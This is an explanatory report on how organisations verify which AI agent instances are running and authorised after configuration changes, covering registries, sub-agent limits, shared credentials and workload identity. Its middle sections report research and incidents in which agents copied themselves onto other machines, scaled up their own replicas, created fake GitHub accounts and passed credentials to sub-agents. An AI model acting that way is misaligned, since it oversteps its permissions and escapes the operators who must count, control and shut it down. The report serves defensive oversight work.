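# Verifying which AI agent instances are running and authorised after configuration changes

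## What has to be verified and why changes make it harder

An AI agent is a software system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as a search function, an email account or a payment interface. Organisations usually run more than one copy of an agent, and a busy agent may have thousands. Each running copy is an *agent instance*, with its own start, state and end. Verifying a deployment means establishing which instances exist, whether the organisation authorised each one, and whether each still runs what the organisation approved. Software engineers have long done similar work, called configuration management, which *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessadda-Vial, 2026) divides into identifying a system's parts, controlling changes to them, recording their status and auditing the result. For agents, these parts include much more than code. An instance's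 *configuration* is everything set for it that shapes what it does: model version, instructions, tools, permissions, memory sources and host.

A retailer might have a support agent that can look up orders, send email and issue refunds. If the retailer withdraws the refund tool at noon, with 1,000 instances running, an auditor may ask it to show that no instance can still pay out money. Editing the agent takes a minute, but showing that the edit reached every instance is much harder. Amazon's hosting service for agents, AgentCore, creates a new version of the agent with each update. Under the newer of AgentCore's two platform versions, however, sessions already in progress keep using the old agent version until they end, up to eight hours later according to AWS's *microVMs*. An instance that started at 11:59 could therefore keep issuing refunds until 19:59. On Anthropic's hosted platform,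 the retailer could remove the tool from a live session, but only while the session is idle, according to Anthropic's *Session operations*, so it would have to interrupt a busy session first.

Waiting for the old instances to finish isn't enough either, because new ones with the refund tool may keep appearing. Some agents start other instances, called *sub-agents*, to do part of their task. Under the update rules in Anthropic's *Define your agent*, an agent that lists the support agent as a sub-agent keeps using the version it listed until someone updates the listing agent too. The retailer's own software can also keep starting the old version. According to *Prompt Versioning and Rollback* (Nowicki, 2026), a session on the platform selects its version by number, so a program that requests version 7 will keep doing so until someone edits it to request version 8.

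### Six ways to count the same deployment

Before counting agents, someone has to decide what qualifies as one. Teams often label agents as "automation". Rack2Cloud's *Nobody Knows How Many AI Agents They’re Running*, a practitioner's blog post with examples rather than data, mentions a ticket-triage job that classifies support requests, assigns them to queues and escalates unusual ones. If a model chooses those actions, the job is an agent, even if its team calls it automation.

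Even with the scope settled, the retailer could truthfully give the auditor six different numbers. The figures here are invented for illustration.

| What is counted | Number at noon | How the number arises |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | 1 | The retailer maintains a single support agent |
| Published versions | 8 | Version 8 is the one without the refund tool |
| Open sessions | 1,400 | Customers can return to any of these conversations; 850 have a live process |
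| Running instances | 1,000 | 850 serve a session directly; other instances started the remaining 150 |
| Sub-agents | 150 | Each works inside the session of the instance that started it |
| Credentials | 3 | All instances in a region share one |

An agent's definition is what its developers maintain, and a published version is a frozen copy of that definition. Platforms differ in how strictly they separate the two. Snowflake's *Cortex Agent versioning* describes a "live" version that developers can edit at any time and named versions that nobody can alter. On AgentCore, an agent's default address automatically moves to the newest version, so publishing a version also puts it into service unless the operator has set up a separate production address.

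Sessions and instances are easy to confuse, and vendors' terms add to the confusion. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* defines a session as "a running agent instance within an environment". On AgentCore, a session's identifier can be reused after the session ends, and a request that does so creates a new execution environment. One session identifier may therefore refer to several instances in succession, or to none at a given moment.

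A *credential* is the secret or signed token that an instance uses to prove its identity and gain access. Access systems already log credentials, but counting them can greatly understate the number of instances. In this case, there are 3 credentials for 1,000 instances. Microsoft's guidance on Entra Agent ID, an identity service for agents, advises customers not to create a separate identity for each replica, saying that this adds overhead without any benefit for audit or access control. The advice makes sense for deciding who may read what, but it doesn't help the retailer count instances, because a log with three identities looks the same whether 1,000 or 1,400 instances are using them. Many organisations have even less information. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a figure of 45.6% for organisations that run their agents on shared API keys.

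Otsuka and colleagues also draw the distinction that comes closest to what the auditor wants to count. They separate the identity of a model (the trained artefact), an agent (the configured deployment) and a workload (one specific execution on one specific host), and they treat authority delegated by a person as something any of the three can carry. The platform issues a *workload identity* to a running program based on what it observes about the program, regardless of what the program reports about itself. This identity can distinguish thousands of instances of one configuration and prove which process is communicating, but it doesn't establish what that process will do next.

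Legal scholars face the same counting problem when they consider liability. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that spawns seventeen instances of itself, which could be counted as one agent or seventeen. Its test looks for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires, and might well count the seventeen as one. That may be a sensible way to assign blame, but it doesn't help the retailer, who has to check all seventeen because each could hold its own copy of the refund tool. Official guidance hasn't yet settled what counts as one agent. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or last only for a task, and whether identity should be tied to particular hardware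 or software. The NCCoE still invites comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which also lists a summary of those already received.

### When an agent counts as running

Suppose that 300 of the retailer's 1,000 instances are working at noon and 700 are waiting for a customer to reply. Anthropic's platform gives each session one of four statuses: idle, running, rescheduling or terminated. A list of only the running sessions will miss the 700 idle ones, which still have the refund tool and will use it when the customer writes back. The idle status also doesn't show whether a session has finished, because a session goes idle instead of terminating when it completes its work, and it can be idle while a workflow it launched is still in progress.

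Some agents have no running process at all. By default, AgentCore ends a session after 15 minutes without activity, though operators can set this limit from one minute to eight hours (AWS, *LifecycleConfiguration*). The computing environment then disappears, but the customer can reopen the conversation. Newer services allow longer gaps before an agent resumes. *Amazon launches runtime instances for Bedrock agents* (Tarre, 2026) describes sessions that last up to 14 days and that teams can stop while idle and restart later. Microsoft's hosted agents restore their saved state when a session resumes (InfoQ, 2026).

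An agent between calls can also keep everything it needs to act again. Rack2Cloud calls this "dormant, not decommissioned". The process has ended, but the tool grants are still active, the webhook (an address that starts the agent when another system sends it a message) is still registered, and the schedule will start the agent again tomorrow. If the retailer has a nightly job that calls version 7, even a perfect search of every machine at noon will miss that version, and the job will start it at two in the morning with access to the refund tool.

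Sorting agents into three states is therefore safer. An executing instance is working, an idle instance has a process but is waiting, and a dormant agent has no process but has a session, trigger or schedule that can restart it with its permissions intact. Executing and idle instances both count as running. Dormant agents are listed separately and get the same check. For the retailer, this gives 1,000 running instances and 550 dormant sessions, plus the nightly job. The status filter would have given 300.

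### What makes an instance authorised

Determining whether an instance is authorised requires two records. The *registry* lists the agents, versions and numbers of instances the organisation has authorised. The *inventory* lists the instances that someone has observed running, authorised or not. *Reconciliation* means comparing the two and resolving every difference. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, six cyber security agencies from five countries recommend that organisations keep a trusted registry, reconcile it periodically against the live set of agents, and deny access to any agent or key missing from the registry.

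*Recursive Governance* (2026) would combine the two records. It argues that a list which people update at review time can never match agents whose state changes while they run, and proposes a live inventory that also blocks any agent without validated status from executing. The criticism of slow lists is fair, but the inventory can only block agents that pass through its check. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, point out that identity checks, policy decisions and logs all depend on the agent presenting itself, which ungoverned agents are the least likely to do. They look for such agents by comparing sources for disagreements, which is impossible with a single record.

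An instance counts as authorised when four conditions hold together.

1. It has a known owner, a person or team that answers for it. Microsoft's identity service has a field for this, the "sponsor", whom staff can contact in a security incident, although Microsoft describes it as something an agent identity *can* have.
2. It runs an approved configuration. To make the comparison exact, the registry can hold a *digest* of each approved configuration, a short fingerprint computed from the data that changes if any part of the data changes. *Attestation* supplies the other side: evidence, usually signed, of what software and settings are running in a given place.
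3. It has permission to run here and now. A version approved for testing isn't thereby approved for production, and an approval for one region or one month doesn't extend to the next.
4. The number of instances is within the limit. This condition is odd, because it belongs to the group. If the limit is 1,000 and 1,001 are running, each may pass the other three conditions, and the retailer needs a rule, such as "the last to start", to say which one is surplus.

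Setting authorised against running gives four cases:

| | Running | Not running |
|---|---|---|
| **Authorised** | The expected case, until something changes | Spare capacity, a finished task or a crash; any permissions left in place remain usable |
| **Not authorised** | An unregistered, stale or surplus instance, which needs action | Retired, or dormant and able to return |

An *unregistered instance* matches no entry in the registry. A *stale instance* is still running a configuration whose approval the organisation has withdrawn or replaced. The difference affects the response because a stale instance has an owner to call, while an unregistered one may not. Oswal and Cadeddu consider a running workload with a credential that appears in no code a serious governance problem, but not an agent that exists in code and was never deployed.

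At noon the retailer's 1,000 instances all moved from the top left cell to the bottom left, though nothing inside them had changed. An hour later the *orchestrator*, the system that starts, places, restarts and stops instances, might still report 1,000, with 640 on version 8 and 360 on version 7. Anyone watching only the total would think nothing had happened. The 550 dormant sessions belong in the right-hand cells, and which cell they move to when they resume depends on the platform. An AgentCore session should resume on whichever version its address points to at that time, which is version 7 if someone pinned the address to it.

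### How a change undoes an earlier check

The retailer changed its agent openly, and the change produced a new version number. Many changes leave no such record, and they can invalidate a check even when the list of instances stays the same. Oswal and Cadeddu write that for deployed agents the trust decision "is made once and consumed continuously", though their paper is a vendor's design argument, not an evaluation. The platforms' own documentation supports this claim in several places.

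An agent usually reaches its model over a network, at an address that another team or company controls. If requests to that address start going to a different model, the agent's process, settings and version number stay the same, but any earlier test of its behaviour was run on a model it no longer uses.

An agent's instructions can change even when its original prompt does not. On Anthropic's platform, the system prompt, the standing instructions that a session starts with, cannot change during the session, but on models that support it an operator can append further system-level guidance. A digest of the original prompt would still match after such an addition. Other platforms apply edits sooner. On *Agyn* (2026), an open-source system for running agents, the next message after an edit starts an instance from the new definition without a restart, so a check made before that message applies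 to the previous instance.

A version number is most misleading about an agent's tools. Anthropic lets operators replace the tools of a single live session, or override them when the session starts, without creating a new agent version. The retailer could therefore have an instance correctly labelled version 8 that can issue refunds, because a developer put the refund tool back for one awkward case. Editing a tool's description is a subtler change. The model reads these descriptions to decide which tool to call, so an edit changes the agent's behaviour without changing its code or version.

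Permissions are often stored outside the agent. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* explains that when an operator replaces a key in Anthropic's vault, running sessions use the new value on their next call. If the new key grants more access than the old one, every running instance gains that access. In Microsoft's scheme, an administrator can revoke a permission for all agents of a kind at once. But a revocation can also fail to take effect. The six agencies warn that if a system checks entitlements only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an outdated "allow" decision long after the organisation has withdrawn the permission.

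A host can stop being acceptable while an instance is running on it, either because the rules about location changed or because someone updated an underlying software component. Anthropic's platform has a check for location rules that could be adapted to other kinds of change. An operator can pin an agent to processing in the United States, and the platform compares that pin with the workspace's list of allowed locations on every turn of a session. If the list no longer allows the pinned location, the platform rejects further turns, even in sessions already running.

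A change of owner leaves no technical trace. If the engineer who is accountable for the support agent leaves the company on Friday, the same 1,000 instances still run the same configuration on Monday and every digest matches, but none of them still meets the first of the four conditions.

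## How agent instances are started, copied and left running

The retailer's 1,000 instances came about in several ways. Most resulted from a number, a schedule or a definition that someone had approved earlier, and nobody decided to start each one individually. To establish who authorised an instance, an auditor therefore has to find out how it came about.

| How the instance arises | Trace it usually leaves | Who could have approved it |
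|---|---|---|
| A person starts it | A start request under that person's account | That person, if their role allows it |
| An orchestrator starts or restarts it | An entry in the orchestrator's log, under the orchestrator's own account | Whoever set the number of instances to keep running |
| A schedule or incoming event wakes it | The schedule's run history, or the message that came in | Whoever created the schedule or trigger |
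| Another agent starts it | A tool call in the parent's log, and sometimes nothing outside the parent's session | Whoever allowed the parent to start sub-agents |
| Someone clones a definition and runs the clone | A new definition with its own name and history | The person who cloned it, if the organisation lets them approve agents |
| Someone restores a saved state | A restore entry on the host, but possibly nothing in the agent's own log | Whoever runs the host or its backups |
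| Someone copies a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) to another machine and runs them | A large file transfer, then activity on a machine that the organisation may not control | Whoever is responsible for the weights |

The auditor can trace an instance started by hand directly to a named person, but tracing one started by an orchestrator takes more steps. In Kubernetes, a widely used open-source orchestrator, an operator declares which version of a program should run and how many copies. Kubernetes keeps comparing that declaration with what is running and replaces any copy that has crashed. If the retailer's staff stop 40 leftover version 7 instances by hand but leave the declaration at version 7, Kubernetes will start 40 more. To find a human approver, the auditor has to look up who last edited the declaration. Many operators also let the number of copies vary with demand,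 in which case that person approved a range rather than an exact count.

Sometimes an agent controls the orchestrator. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI asked agents to keep the load on a Kubernetes service balanced, without telling them to copy themselves, and watched whether they would respond to an overload by deploying more replicas of themselves. It reports that larger models within a family showed a higher risk of doing so. Some families scaled up aggressively while others kept to their constraints, and models with explicit reasoning tended to be more restrained. Calling this "self-replication" overstates it, since adding replicas is a normal way to balance load, but it still changes how many instances are running. If the agent uses the same account as the engineers, the log won't show which of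 them requested the extra replicas. A maximum that the agent cannot edit would at least limit their number.

Starting instances from incoming events leaves part of the decision to outsiders. If every email to the retailer's support address starts an instance, the person who set up that trigger approved the arrangement, but the senders determine how many instances start and when. If a failed delivery run prompts 5,000 emails, 5,000 instances could start unless a queue holds some of them back.

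### How one request becomes 121 instances

Suppose the retailer lets each instance start up to three others, to a depth of four. When a customer complains about a late parcel, the support agent starts three sub-agents to check the courier's records, the stock system and the customer's past orders. If each sub-agent starts three more, down to the fourth level, one request can produce 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 instances, including the support agent. In general, if each instance may start up to *b* others to a depth of *d*, and *b* is at least two, the maximum total is (*b*ᵈ⁺¹ − 1) / (*b* − 1).

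| Sub-agents each instance may start | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 15 | 31 | 63 |
| 3 | 13 | 40 | 121 | 364 |
| 4 | 21 | 85 | 341 | 1,365 |

Whoever chose "three" and "four" approved all 121 instances, perhaps without calculating the total. Eight such requests at once would nearly use up a limit of 1,000 instances. If all 850 live sessions made the same request, the total would be 102,850.

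Lowering the depth from four to three leaves 40 instances, because 81 of the 121 are in the last generation. Keeping the depth at four but letting each instance start two others instead of three leaves 31. A depth limit works only if each new instance inherits its parent's position in the tree. A sub-agent at the bottom cannot start another directly, but it might still create a scheduled job or email the support address. The resulting instance would start at depth zero, with room for another 120 below it.

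A cap on the total avoids this if the platform keeps one count for the whole request and includes instances started through such indirect routes. With a cap of 25, the first three generations use 13 places, which leaves 12 for the 27 instances in the fourth. The platform refuses the other 15, and the operator has to decide whether the parents should wait, do the work themselves or report a failure.

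The arithmetic above holds if "up to three" means three sub-agents over an instance's whole life. If it means three at a time, an instance can start a replacement whenever a sub-agent finishes, and 121 is only the limit on how many run at once. If each sub-agent takes ten minutes, a single parent could start 144 during an eight-hour session. Limiting the parent's lifetime to one hour would reduce that to 18.

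A one-hour lifetime limit on each instance doesn't keep the whole task within an hour if every child gets a fresh hour. A parent can start a child in its 59th minute, and that child can do the same. At a depth of four, the last instance could still be working almost five hours after the customer's request. Each child has to inherit its parent's deadline for everything to finish within the hour. The platform also needs a rule for children whose parent has crashed, since they may otherwise keep running with no parent to report to.

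Official guidance supports limits of this kind without giving numbers. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance warns that operators can't always see when agents spawn sub-agents or follow long chains of delegation. It recommends forbidding agents from delegating without approval unless there is an expiry timer and a record of who passed which authority to whom. That record depends on identifiers that link each sub-agent to its parent. The guidance also recommends rate limits that interrupt long-running tasks, and one of its invented scenarios illustrates why. In part of it, a small orchestration flaw is enough, without an attacker, to keep agents replanning and handing each other vague sub-tasks until the system runs short of resources.

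### Copying a definition, a running state or a model

An agent's definition is the easiest part to copy because it is mostly text. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, discusses OpenClaw, an open-source framework whose agents consist of a small set of text files. These agents can reproduce by copying only those files, whereas getting a frontier model's weights out and running them elsewhere is still quite difficult. According to the essay, such agents would probably be about as hard to shut down as computer viruses, though they are not a likely threat to humanity's existence. However, the copies rely more on outside resources. An agent whose model runs at a commercial provider has to keep calling that provider on somebody's account, which gives investigators somewhere to look.

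In the retailer's case, the more likely cause is that a developer cloned version 7 last spring to try out a new greeting. The clone has its own name and, if the developer set it up properly, its own credential. Withdrawing the refund tool from the support agent doesn't affect the clone.

Copying a running state is more awkward, because a snapshot of an instance can contain its memory and files, including the conversation so far, any unfinished steps and any credentials it held. Platforms use saved states to resume a session after a pause, which works as long as the original has stopped. Suppose instance A receives a one-hour access token at 11:50, and the host takes a snapshot at 11:55. At 12:05 an engineer who wrongly thinks that A has crashed restores the snapshot on another machine as instance B. B now has A's token, session identifier and next step, which is to refund order 4471, so both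 instances send the refund request.

The payment service can't tell the two instances apart. It checks that the token is genuine, unexpired and valid for refunds, but not how many programs hold it. Both instances pass because they hold the same token, and the log records two requests from one identity, so anyone who counts identities will count one instance. The customer may receive two refunds unless both requests carry the same transaction number and the service rejects the repeat. Instance B also has the refund tool again, five minutes after the retailer withdrew it, because its snapshot was taken before the change.

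The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance recommends that each agent have its own keys and authenticate with a fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call. This stops an attacker from reusing a recorded proof. But if the snapshot included the signing key, B can produce valid proofs too, and the check can't distinguish it from A. The retailer could keep the key outside the copied memory, for example in the host's security hardware. Or the platform could discard saved credentials at every restore and issue new ones, so that B at least has its own identity.

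Two instances can share an identity without a snapshot if one gives its credentials to the other. In some test runs by the AI safety group Palisade Research, an agent created a sub-agent and passed it credentials that the first agent had obtained from a server, according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*.

A copy of a model contains only its weights. To become another support agent, it needs the retailer's instructions, tools and permissions, and a machine that can run it. The retailer never holds the weights if it rents its model from a provider. If it runs an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the weights), its engineers may routinely copy them when they add a server. An unauthorised copy of a private model is more serious, because the developer can't monitor it or switch it off.

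### What outlives an instance

Some of what an instance started may continue after the instance ends. For example, an agent can create a scheduled job, like the retailer's nightly one, to check on a customer's parcel on Friday. If the agent creates the job under its own account, the scheduler's record may not include any person's name.

Accounts can last longer still, and may be on systems the organisation doesn't run. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents internet access during cyber tests. Some of them created fake accounts on the code-hosting site GitHub. Stopping the agents wouldn't have disabled these accounts, but GitHub later did so, according to Eastern Eye's *When Anthropic and OpenAI crossed the line*.

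An instance can also leave an access token in a file, a log or a shared memory store, where a later instance could find it. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends replacing long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete, and revoking any extra rights as soon as a sub-task finishes. Expiry works even if everyone has forgotten that the token exists.

Queued messages are easy to overlook because they look like finished work. Suppose an instance puts "refund order 4471" in a queue at 11:58 and ends a minute later. The retailer withdraws the refund tool at noon. At 12:05 the payment program reads the message and pays the refund, even if no instance of the support agent is still running. The same guidance calls for integrity and freshness checks on messages, but a seven-minute-old message would pass most freshness checks. To stop this refund, the payment program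 would have to check whether the version that sent the message still has permission to issue refunds, or the retailer would have to clear the queue when it withdrew the tool.

There is little data on how often any of this happens. A Cloud Security Alliance survey found unknown AI agents in the IT environments of 82% of enterprises, TechInformed reported. Token Security, a vendor with an interest in the result, commissioned the survey, and the figure doesn't separate forgotten agents from ones that were never registered.

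### Tests of self-replication

An agent that copied itself onto an outside machine would leave few entries in the retailer's records. Researchers have been testing whether agents can do this, and the results depend heavily on how success is defined. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark run in a controlled command-line environment, defines self-replication as creating "a separate, running copy with equivalent functionality" on an accessible device, so a copied file that never runs doesn't count. Eight frontier models succeeded on 65% of model-task combinations.

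At AISI, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families that separately test whether an agent can obtain resources and model weights, copy itself onto new computers and stay there. They tested five frontier models and concluded that none was yet a credible threat, although the models succeeded on many components of replication and were improving quickly. The tests ran in a sealed environment, with simulated versions of outside services such as payment processors where possible.

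The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that the best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 of the 20 evaluations, and that two models had passed 60% by summer 2025. The models did best on simplified versions of the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto the computers and keep access to them. The institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions at that time, and had seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

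A score of 60% on components is very different from a 60% chance of replicating. If an agent had to pass four stages in a row, with an independent 60% chance at each, it would pass all four about 13% of the time. That figure is only an illustration, because real stages aren't independent and a real agent could try again. The AI Security Institute mainly uses RepliBench as evidence that a model can't replicate, since a model that can't do all the parts probably can't do the whole. That evidence weakens as scores rise. The institute's blog lists no newer self-replication result up to 26 October 2026, so the 60% describes models from more than a year earlier.

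In May 2026, Palisade tested whether agents could break into another computer on a test network and set up a working copy of a model there (*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts, compared with 6% for the older Opus 4. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33%, compared with 0% for GPT-5. Palisade also showed a chain of three hops, in which a new copy produced the next one.

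Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were installing an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, rather than copying themselves. In the same series of tests, that Qwen model succeeded 19% of the time, and a smaller one, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded 33% of the time. The researchers had planted the weaknesses that the agents exploited. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist outside the study, compared such test environments to "soft jelly", Futurism reported. He also argued that sending 100 gigabytes across a company network for every new copy would be very hard to miss.

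A smaller model would be easier to hide, and Anthropic looked at that possibility in October 2026. Its researchers set up eight simulated consumer devices with a deliberately exposed connection and told an agent to spread across them. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. But GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and ran on a separate server. It installed a far smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device, and no other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it.

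Small models could do many of the individual steps but struggled to finish the whole. Hardware was also an obstacle. The researchers ran a mid-sized model across 15 cheap television boxes, which together produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, so a 300-token reply would take almost 13 minutes. Anthropic still expects small models to be capable of autonomous replication by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*.

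Writing the necessary code is a narrower skill that more models already have. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) asked models to write a program through which a language model could reproduce, and counted a success only if the copy produced a working copy in turn. Five of nine flagship models succeeded, as did two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. None of the 18 compressed models run locally did. That fits Anthropic's finding that the models small enough to spread easily are still the least able to do it.

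Outside experts disagree about how much Anthropic's experiment shows. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called it an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver was more worried, because a program that can improvise its way onto unfamiliar devices, with no central service to switch off, could be hard to contain. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought the scenario reasonable to consider but cautioned against treating it as a prediction, since nobody yet knows how likely it is. Martin's criticism of the experiment is fair, given the open devices and the outside server. It applies less to the forecast, because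 Palisade's scores rose from almost nothing to 33% and 81% between model generations.

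## Recording what is authorised and identifying each instance

An unexpected instance is far more likely to come from a forgotten schedule than from a model that copied itself. Either way, the retailer can recognise it as unexpected only if it has a registry of the instances it expects. Each instance also needs its own identity so that the retailer can match it to a registry entry.

### What a registry entry contains

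In May 2026 NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. Its report stressed the importance of detailed records of deployed models, agents, identities and outside suppliers, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. ABT Labs, a little-known research group, lists specific fields, including a named owner, an accountable executive, a risk tier and a status (active, suspended or decommissioned). An entry used to check running instances also needs the number of instances, their locations and a digest. The retailer's entry might look like this on the day it withdraws the refund tool, with all details invented.

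| Field | Entry for the support agent |
|---|---|
| Owner | Maria Costa, head of support systems; deputy, Tom Reid |
| Purpose | Answer customers' questions about their orders and deliveries |
| Approved configuration | Version 8, digest beginning 9f3c, from noon on 26 October 2026 |
| Tools and data allowed | Order lookup and email; orders from the last two years, no card numbers |
| Where it may run | Production systems in Europe, North America and Asia |
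| Maximum number of instances | 1,000 including sub-agents: 450 in Europe, 350 in North America, 200 in Asia |
| May it start sub-agents? | Yes, up to three per instance, to a depth of two, all on version 8 |
| Review date | 25 January 2027 |
| End date | 30 April 2027 |

The entry names a deputy so that it still has an owner when Costa leaves. The purpose is the only field that no program can check, but it helps a reviewer. If a developer asks for a tool that changes delivery addresses, Costa has to decide whether "answer questions" covers it. Without a stated purpose, an agent can pick up one reasonable tool after another until it does a job that nobody approved. The Kantara Initiative, a digital identity industry group, uses the term "identity drift" for the general problem of an agent's capabilities changing while its authorisation stays the same, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara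 finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*.

The digest needs a note of what it was computed from. If the retailer used only the system prompt, someone could put the refund tool back and the digest would still match. The entry also lists the tools in words, because a reviewer can't tell from "9f3c" whether the agent can issue refunds.

Ordinary updates also need an overlap between versions. When version 9 arrives, sessions on version 8 may continue for eight hours, so the entry should approve both versions for that time and state when approval of version 8 ends. Otherwise every routine update would make 1,000 instances stale at once, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarm. The refund case has no overlap because the retailer wants every version 7 instance to count as stale from noon.

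The maximum is split into regional shares because, if the entry listed only "1,000" and each of the three regional orchestrators enforced that figure separately, 3,000 instances could run without any of them detecting a breach. The sub-agent limits allow 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 instances for a single request, and all 13 count towards the 1,000.

A missed review date should trigger a reminder to Costa, but the permission should expire on its end date even if nobody acts. The retailer also has to keep superseded entries, because an auditor may ask in December what it had authorised at 11:59 on 26 October, and an overwritten entry would no longer show that.

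A registry entry also spares people from approving instances one by one. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo warn in NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* that people who face constant approval requests start clicking "allow" by reflex. A manager who had to approve each of 12 sub-agents for every late parcel would probably do the same. With a registry entry, Costa considers the limits once and the orchestrator applies them.

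The agents, and ideally the developers who deploy them, shouldn't be able to edit the registry. ABT Labs adds the rule "No registry entry means no credentials", which the organisation can enforce at least for the credentials it issues. But a developer can create, change or delete an agent inside a business application without involving the central identity system, as Pankit Desai of the security company Sequretek points out in PCQuest's *From human users to AI agents*. Desai's company sells identity security, but the point is easy to confirm in any application with a "create agent" button. The retailer would have to connect those applications to the registry too, or forbid developers from using the button.

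### Why a shared credential defeats verification

The retailer's instances currently share three credentials, one per region. Suppose that at 12:20 the payment service logs a £400 refund under the European credential. It accepted the request because the credential is genuine and still allows refunds. The log won't show which European instance made the request, whether that instance was running version 7 or 8, or even whether the caller was one of the retailer's instances. NIST explains that a static API key doesn't prove identity, because any person or program that has the key can use it. The same is true of ordinary "bearer" tokens, which work for whoever presents them.

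The retailer could remove refund rights from all three credentials, which would work well here because no approved version needs them. This fix would be much harder if version 8 could still refund up to £20 and version 7 had no limit, because both versions would look like the same caller to the payment service. If one European instance misbehaved, cancelling the European credential would also stop every other instance in Europe.

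Sharing a credential also makes instances hard to count, because the traffic shows only the minimum number running. If an instance can make at most six calls a minute and the log shows 3,000 calls a minute under the European credential, at least 500 instances must be using it, which is 50 over the regional limit. But a thousand instances making three calls a minute each would produce the same log.

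Agents that use a person's account are even harder to identify. The FedScoop opinion piece *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* notes that the log then names an employee's account without showing whether the employee or an agent acted. According to NIST, the practice is common with agents that run on staff computers, where it also makes a central registry hard to maintain. Agents can also share any credential that software can copy, as OpenAI's agents did with access details for the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

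One remedy is to tie each token to a cryptographic key that the caller must prove it holds. NIST recommends one such method, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, against token theft. But as with the restored snapshot, instances that share a key can't be told apart, so each instance needs a unique key.

### How a platform issues an identity to each instance

Giving every instance its own key is difficult. A key stored in the agent's files is included in every copy of those files, and if the instance fetches the key with a password, the password has to be stored somewhere. Workload identity avoids this problem by having the platform examine the instance instead of requiring it to present a secret.

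The best-known scheme is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open framework for issuing cryptographic identities to running programs. SPIRE is software that implements it, and Booth and colleagues list both among the standards NIST is considering for agents. For the support agent, the process would work as follows.

1. An operator writes a matching rule: a process on an approved host may have the identity "support-agent" if it runs under the right service account and comes from the approved software image. The operator can generate this rule from the registry entry, so that the two don't drift apart.
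2. Each host proves to a central server that it is one of the retailer's machines, for example with a document signed by the cloud provider.
3. When an instance starts, it asks a small SPIRE program on its host for an identity. It sends no password. (SPIRE's documentation calls this local program an "agent", though it contains no AI model.)
4. The local program asks the operating system and the orchestrator which process made the request, which account it runs under and which image it came from. The instance can't alter the answers unless it has taken control of the host.
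5. If the answers match a rule, the central server signs a certificate for the instance, valid for one hour by default. The certificate goes with a private key that the local program has just generated. If nothing matches, the instance gets no identity.
6. The instance presents the certificate each time it opens a connection, and proves that it holds the private key. The payment service checks both, and then decides whether "support-agent" may issue refunds.

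SPIFFE establishes who is calling, but the payment service still needs its own rules about what that caller may do. Because the certificates are short-lived, a stolen one soon stops working.

In a typical SPIRE installation, every instance that matches a rule gets the same name, so counting names doesn't give the number of instances. The retailer's 1,000 instances would have 1,000 private keys but a single name, and a log that recorded only the name would be less informative than the three shared credentials were. Counting certificates would give too high a number, because SPIRE normally renews each one about halfway through its life. An instance that ran all day would use about 48 certificates, so 1,000 such instances would use about 48,000.

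Adding an identifier to the name that is unique to each instance while it runs, as in *support-agent/europe/7f3a*, distinguishes one instance from another. The payment service can base its rules on the first part of the name and log the whole name. This also addresses Microsoft's objection to giving every replica a separate identity, which was mostly about overhead, because nobody has to manage permissions for 7f3a separately.

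Sub-agents are harder to identify because the local SPIRE program identifies processes, and some agent software runs several agents inside one process. If instance 7f3a and its three sub-agents share a process, SPIRE will issue one identity for all four. SpruceID (2026), an identity company that responded to NIST's request for comments, proposes running each agent in its own environment, similar to a software container, and attaching the identity to that environment. This gives a clear count but requires starting an environment for every sub-agent, even one that runs for four seconds. Alternatively, the program that starts the sub-agents could issue a signed identifier to each. This adds less overhead, but the count is then only as reliable as that program.

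### Tracing an instance back to a person

A unique name shows which instance acted. To show why that instance was running, the platform also has to record where it came from. Suppose that at 14:02 Costa asks the support agent to email every customer whose parcel is late, and one customer receives somebody else's address.

| Instance | Started by | Original requester | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7f3a | Maria Costa | Maria Costa | 0 |
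| 81c2 | 7f3a | Maria Costa | 1 |
| 9d40 | 81c2 | Maria Costa | 2 |

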